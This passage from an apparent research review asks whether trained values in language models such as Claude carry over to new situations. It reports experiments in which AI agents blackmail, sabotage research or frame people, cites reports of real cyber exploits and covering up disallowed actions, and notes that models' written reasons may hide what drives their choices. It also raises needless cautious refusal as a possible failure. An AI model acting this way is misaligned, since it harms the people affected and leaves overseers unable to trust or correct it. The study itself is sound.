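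Averages can also make a model look less human than it is. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer survey questions as people from 15 countries would. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' average answers as those averages were from one another, or 1.94 times with optimised prompts. But the questions had four options, scored 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 on the common scale. If a country's average is 0.5, every possible answer is at least 0.17 away from it, while another country's average could easily be 0.55. An ordinary citizen's answers would therefore also look unusual beside national averages. Comparing individual respondents with these averages too would show how much of the gap this explains.

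A model's agreement with someone on one issue, such as hierarchy, is a poor guide to whether it agrees with them on others, such as risk. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the results were close to chance, both for human survey data and for models answering on the countries' behalf.

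### Whether trained dispositions carry over to new situations

A disposition is more like a value if it also guides behaviour in situations unlike those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and it fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas produced the same improvement. The model trained on this advice also did best overall on a broader automated audit.

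The model's generalization from advising people to acting well itself is good evidence that it learned more than a habit of refusing particular temptations, but weaker evidence that it learned any specific value. It may have learned to be cautious whenever a situation looks like a test of ethics. Researchers could distinguish a specific value from this general caution by using dilemmas in which the cautious choice is wrong. For example, a cautious model might refuse to pass on a medical warning because the message contains private information.

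The training also didn't affect all of the model's behaviour equally. Before the training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the models don't fully identify with the Claude character. A value that belongs to a character could still guide nearly everything a model does while playing that character, but might not apply when a user asks the model to play another one.

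One of their experiments bears directly on inductive bias. They trained models on the same ordinary conversations, but first trained some of them on stories about well-behaved AIs. Those models misbehaved less, and since the conversations were the same, the difference came from the starting weights. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. With a larger set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

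These results are encouraging, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Good results on fictional dilemmas don't rule out such behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misconduct on separate audits, and warn that their tests cover a limited range of situations.

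Results from other tests are mixed. In *AM-Bench*, a 2026 suite of tests for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and gave full reasons in 99.5% of scenarios. But *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on written rules caused unwanted changes beyond the behaviour it was meant to improve. On questions designed to reveal wider misalignment, a judge flagged between 15.0% and 40.5% of the trained models' answers as subtly misaligned, compared with 1.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The rate was highest after training on rules grounded in values. Some of the flagged answers were only politically sensitive, and none of the models showed egregious misalignment.

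When good behaviour carries over, researchers still have to work out which value it reflects. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes training models on one of four constitutions. One judges actions by their consequences, one follows Kant's ethics of duty, one describes a virtuous agent and one describes a subordinate. All four would probably forbid blackmail, so a model that refuses to do it could be following any of them. The constitutions would conflict over an order to tell a harmless lie that helps many people. The Kantian model should refuse and the consequentialist model should comply, but the subordinate model might also comply because it was ordered to. Researchers could tell those last two apart by presenting the same situation without the order.

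A model's written reasons can suggest which value guides its choice, but they are becoming less reliable evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could therefore write about duty while something else determines its choice. If changing the facts relevant to duty leaves the choice the same, and changing the likely consequences reverses it, the researcher should rely on the choices rather than the explanation.
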